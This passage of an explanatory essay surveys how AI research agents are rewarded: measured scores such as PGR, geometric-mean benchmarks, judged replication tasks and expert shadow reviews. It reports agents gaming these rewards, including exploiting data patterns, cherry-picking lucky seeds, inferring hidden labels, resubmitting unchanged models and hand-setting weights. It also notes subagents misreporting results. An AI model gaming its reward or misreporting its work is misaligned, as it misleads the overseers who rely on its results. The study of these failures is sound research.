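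The zeros for failed code help explain this. If the maths ideas that ran had an average accuracy of 45% throughout, the whole increase could come from the share that ran rising from 56% to 76%, without the ideas getting any better. Si and colleagues found that ideas the model had reasoned about for longer were less likely to run, probably because they were more complicated, and that the model's reasoning became much shorter during training.

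The model's ideas also became more repetitive. Versions of two simple changes made up 51 of the 128 ideas for the text problem at the start and 119 by the end. One of these changes was to average model weights over the course of training.

In an invented example, a safe idea runs 95% of the time and gives an accuracy of 50%, while an ambitious one runs 40% of the time and gives 65%. If failed runs score zero, the average rewards are 0.475 and 0.26, so training favours the safe idea. But a researcher who wants a discovery can try the ambitious idea ten times, with a 99% chance that at least one attempt runs, and keep the more accurate method.

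*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) describes an alternative objective that gives more weight to the highest rewards:

$$J_\beta=\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right]$$

Here *R* is the reward, 𝔼 is the average over the model's attempts, and β is a positive number that sets how much the best attempts count. In the example, the ambitious idea has the higher value when β is above about 5.5.

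The same formula gives more credit to luck. If a method's results follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the objective divided by β equals the mean plus βσ²/2. With β at 20, a method whose accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between runs gets as much credit as one with no variation and a mean accuracy 2.5 points higher. A developer who uses this objective would need to rerun the winning methods to check whether they were lucky.

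A large β may also discourage exploration. *CURIO* (2026) points out that it can lead a model to neglect promising directions that currently score poorly, and adds a bonus for outputs that are hard to predict. The bonus doesn't measure scientific novelty, which nobody has a simple formula for.

### A score that agents learned to exploit

Anthropic tested measured rewards on an AI safety problem called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model labels the training data, with some mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. Researchers study it as a small version of a problem people may one day face, when they have to train AI systems more capable than themselves.

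Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The agents proposed training methods, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. They couldn't see the correct labels, but they could submit predictions to a separate server, which returned the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{strong model's score}-\text{weak model's score}}{\text{strong model's score with correct labels}-\text{weak model's score}}$$

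If the weak model gets 60% of the questions right, and the strong model gets 75% after learning from it but would get 80% after learning from correct labels, the PGR is 0.75. If the strong model only matches the weak model, the PGR is 0.

The task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

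The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. Some used accidental patterns in the data to guess the likely answer, and some bypassed the weak model by checking answers another way. Others trained with many random seeds and kept the run that scored highest by luck, or used the scores the server returned to work out some of the hidden labels. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of this. When they patched the environment, the agents found new exploits, and a limit on submissions helped only when it was too strict to be practical.

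Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the project, reports that the team detected and disqualified the hacked entries. The team could do this because people examined the methods as well as the scores. Automatic scoring would have rewarded any exploit nobody had thought to block.

Wen and colleagues found that the best method also worked on new kinds of data, so it was more than an exploit of one test. It reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, and the coding score was about twice the human baseline. The second-best method reached 0.75 on maths but made the strong model worse at coding.

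However, testing on new data doesn't catch every trick. In maths and coding, some methods that relied on accidental patterns also did well on the harder questions that Wen and colleagues had set aside, presumably because those questions contained the same patterns.

A trial with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's training system produced no significant improvement. According to the technical account, the trial used a method that had scored 0.78, so it is unclear whether the method that scored 0.97 would have done better.

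### Testing on what the agents never saw

Chen, Wen and Kirchner made the score harder to exploit in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026). They had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 train small open models to stop ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deceiving users or agreeing with their false beliefs. Five agents worked on each kind for up to 48 hours.

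Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, a separate program calculated the fraction of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score that the new model had closed. The reward was the geometric mean of these fractions. With two benchmarks, closing 64% of one gap and 1% of the other earns 0.08, compared with 0.325 for an ordinary average. A method must improve every benchmark to earn any reward.

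The agents also wrote a short paper about each method, which the system froze before they trained anything. This borrows the main idea of a registered report. One language model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts and another checked that the code matched the paper, but the agents earned no reward for the paper's quality.

For all ten failures, the top method beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times as large. In simulated conversations designed to provoke the bad behaviour, the chosen methods did better than the original models in almost every comparison. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimise only one benchmark, the gains didn't carry over. Using several different measures therefore seems to matter more than whether any one of them is objective. Language models judged some of the benchmarks and all of the conversations,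 so even this measured reward depended partly on judgment.

For seven of the failures, 28 experienced researchers each spent up to eight hours developing a method, and the best agent method beat the best human one every time. The comparison favours the agents, because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the researchers couldn't revise theirs after seeing a result.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the blog version of the study, reports cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for the alignment failure it targeted, and none became a reported method. However, the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and an agent that tried harder might do more damage.

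The blog version also shows that abilities the reward doesn't cover can get worse. The system rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions, but the test was too small to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 percentage points. All ten winning methods lowered their models' scores for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Any one of these drops could be chance, but chance alone would produce ten drops out of ten only about once in 1,000 times.

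### What a measured reward pays for

An agent can't raise a measured result by describing it more favourably. A measured reward can also favour ambitious projects more than a reviewer's fixed bonus for success, which favoured the safe plan B in the earlier example. If the reward is the size of the gain, a 20% chance of gaining 10 percentage points gives plan A an expected reward of 2, while a 90% chance of gaining 1 point gives plan B an expected reward of 0.9. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, broken code scored zero, which worked against this advantage.

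The reward still depends on the outcome, though, so a sound negative result earns nothing. An agent that shows convincingly that a popular method doesn't help gets a PGR of zero, the same as one that tests the method badly. The agent therefore has no reason to do the extra runs that would make the failure informative.

Negative results can still be useful to other agents. Wen and colleagues note that their agents recorded every failed idea, whereas human researchers seldom publish theirs. In one experiment by Chen and colleagues, removing the forum where agents shared their results cut the improvement from 23.3% of the available gap to 17.1%. The forum held successes as well as failures, and each condition had only one run, so the value of the failures is unknown. If they do help, a developer could reward the whole team for its best method instead of each agent for its own.

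The other limit is that someone must first define success as a number. Anthropic says it chose weak-to-strong supervision because that problem has a single objective measure, and that most alignment problems are less tidy. For example, the question of why a training method works has no score for an agent to improve.

### Paying for a faithful replication

One compromise is to train agents on research whose answers are already known. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) introduces Replica, a set of 310 tasks based on 100 well-known papers. The agent receives a paper with one results figure removed and has an hour to reproduce the figure, usually with a smaller version of the experiment.

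They chose a judged reward deliberately. They argue that methods found by pushing up a benchmark tend not to generalise, and that a fixed measure gives an agent a fixed target to exploit. Their judge, a coding agent based on GPT-5.5, can read the agent's code, rerun it and look at the original figure. It gives a score from 0 to 1 for each of five qualities:

- how closely the new figure resembles the original
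- how well it supports the paper's claim
- whether the experiment really tests that claim
- how well the agent used its computing time
- whether it followed its instructions and didn't cheat

The reward is the average of the five scores. For each task, a language model writes a more detailed rubric without seeing the original figure, and the agent never sees the rubric.

Falck and colleagues used these scores to train Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter model that directs a larger coding agent. The judge rated Faraday above both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the training tasks and 60% of tasks from scientific fields it hadn't trained on. In one task, the coding agent tried to set a network's weights by hand when training failed. Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network properly. A reward based only on the figure might have rewarded either approach.

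These comparisons are only as reliable as the judge. Falck and colleagues had experts rank six attempts at each of ten tasks and measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. τ was 0.66 between two runs of the judge, 0.30 between two experts, and 0.19 between the judge and an expert. If there are no ties, the judge and an expert ordered a pair of attempts the same way about 60% of the time, compared with 65% for two experts.

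The ten tasks were unusually hard to agree on because Falck and colleagues had picked those where their judge disagreed most with a simpler judge. On the disputed pairs, the experts sided with the new judge 63% of the time, which could be due to chance. The judge's consistency makes training more stable, but any consistent bias would still accumulate during training.

In a second test, experts ranked Faraday's attempt above both rivals in 29 of 41 cases, where guessing would give about 14. The judge had already rated Faraday much better in all 41, so the result supports the judge's clearest verdicts but can't show that experts prefer Faraday overall.

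Scoring agents against known answers also brings back a preference for particular results. Two of the five scores depend on matching the original figure and supporting its claim. If the published result was wrong, an agent that tests it carefully and reports that it didn't replicate would probably lose points on both. Falck and colleagues avoided most of this problem by choosing respected papers, and they say a larger collection would need judges that can recognise when a result doesn't replicate.

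Falck and colleagues also had a language model write two altered versions of each of ten papers, one with a different dataset and one with a different claim, usually the opposite of the original. For example, one original paper says that a correction step in Adam, a standard training algorithm, matters, and the altered version says it is unnecessary. The judge preferred Faraday to GPT-5.5 on 19 of the 20 versions. But if a reversed claim is false, good research should contradict the target figure, and a high score for supporting it would be a bad sign. Falck and colleagues caution that they never checked the judge's verdicts against people's on these tasks.

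### Judging work that has no metric

The Princeton-led study *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* uses expert judgment where no measure or known answer exists. In what the researchers call a shadow evaluation, an agent receives the main question of a good paper that isn't public yet, and the paper's authors then review the agent's work as they would a conference submission. They have spent months on the same question, so they can spot weak evidence that an ordinary reviewer might miss. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team's summary, credits the idea to co-authors at the UK AI Security Institute.

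The team tried this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One studied the personas that language models adopt, and the other studied how to detect when tabular data no longer resembles a model's training data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing time for experiments.

The agents handled almost all the engineering, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own early ones, but dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data and presented the failures as findings. In the second project, the agent tried a few ways to detect a change and concluded that none could work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

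A reward based on measured results would have been zero both for that agent and for one that had properly proved the same negative result. The expert could tell that this agent's result was unsound and explain why.

Automated reviewers found many of the same faults. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision, but it mostly returned a "weak reject" for papers that the experts rejected outright. It also listed the serious faults among many small ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both papers were poor, so the study can't show whether the automated reviewer would have recognised a good one.

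The team found no significant reward hacking. The agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and the main agent caught the errors when subagents misreported results. This is encouraging, but nobody was training the agents on the experts' scores, so the result is weak evidence of what they would learn from such a reward.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had many of the same problems, so the failures are less likely to have come from one model or its software. Time is the larger obstacle to using shadow evaluations as a reward, because each review can take an expert days and training needs thousands of scores.

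*Into the Unknown* (2026) tries to make expert judgment reusable. It collects 15 open problems from ten scientists, narrows each to a specific follow-up question, and turns the scientist's standard for a good answer into a rubric that an automated grader can apply to many attempts. A scientist could write such a rubric so that a convincing negative answer earns full marks, but the grader would still have to tell a convincing answer from one that only reads like one.
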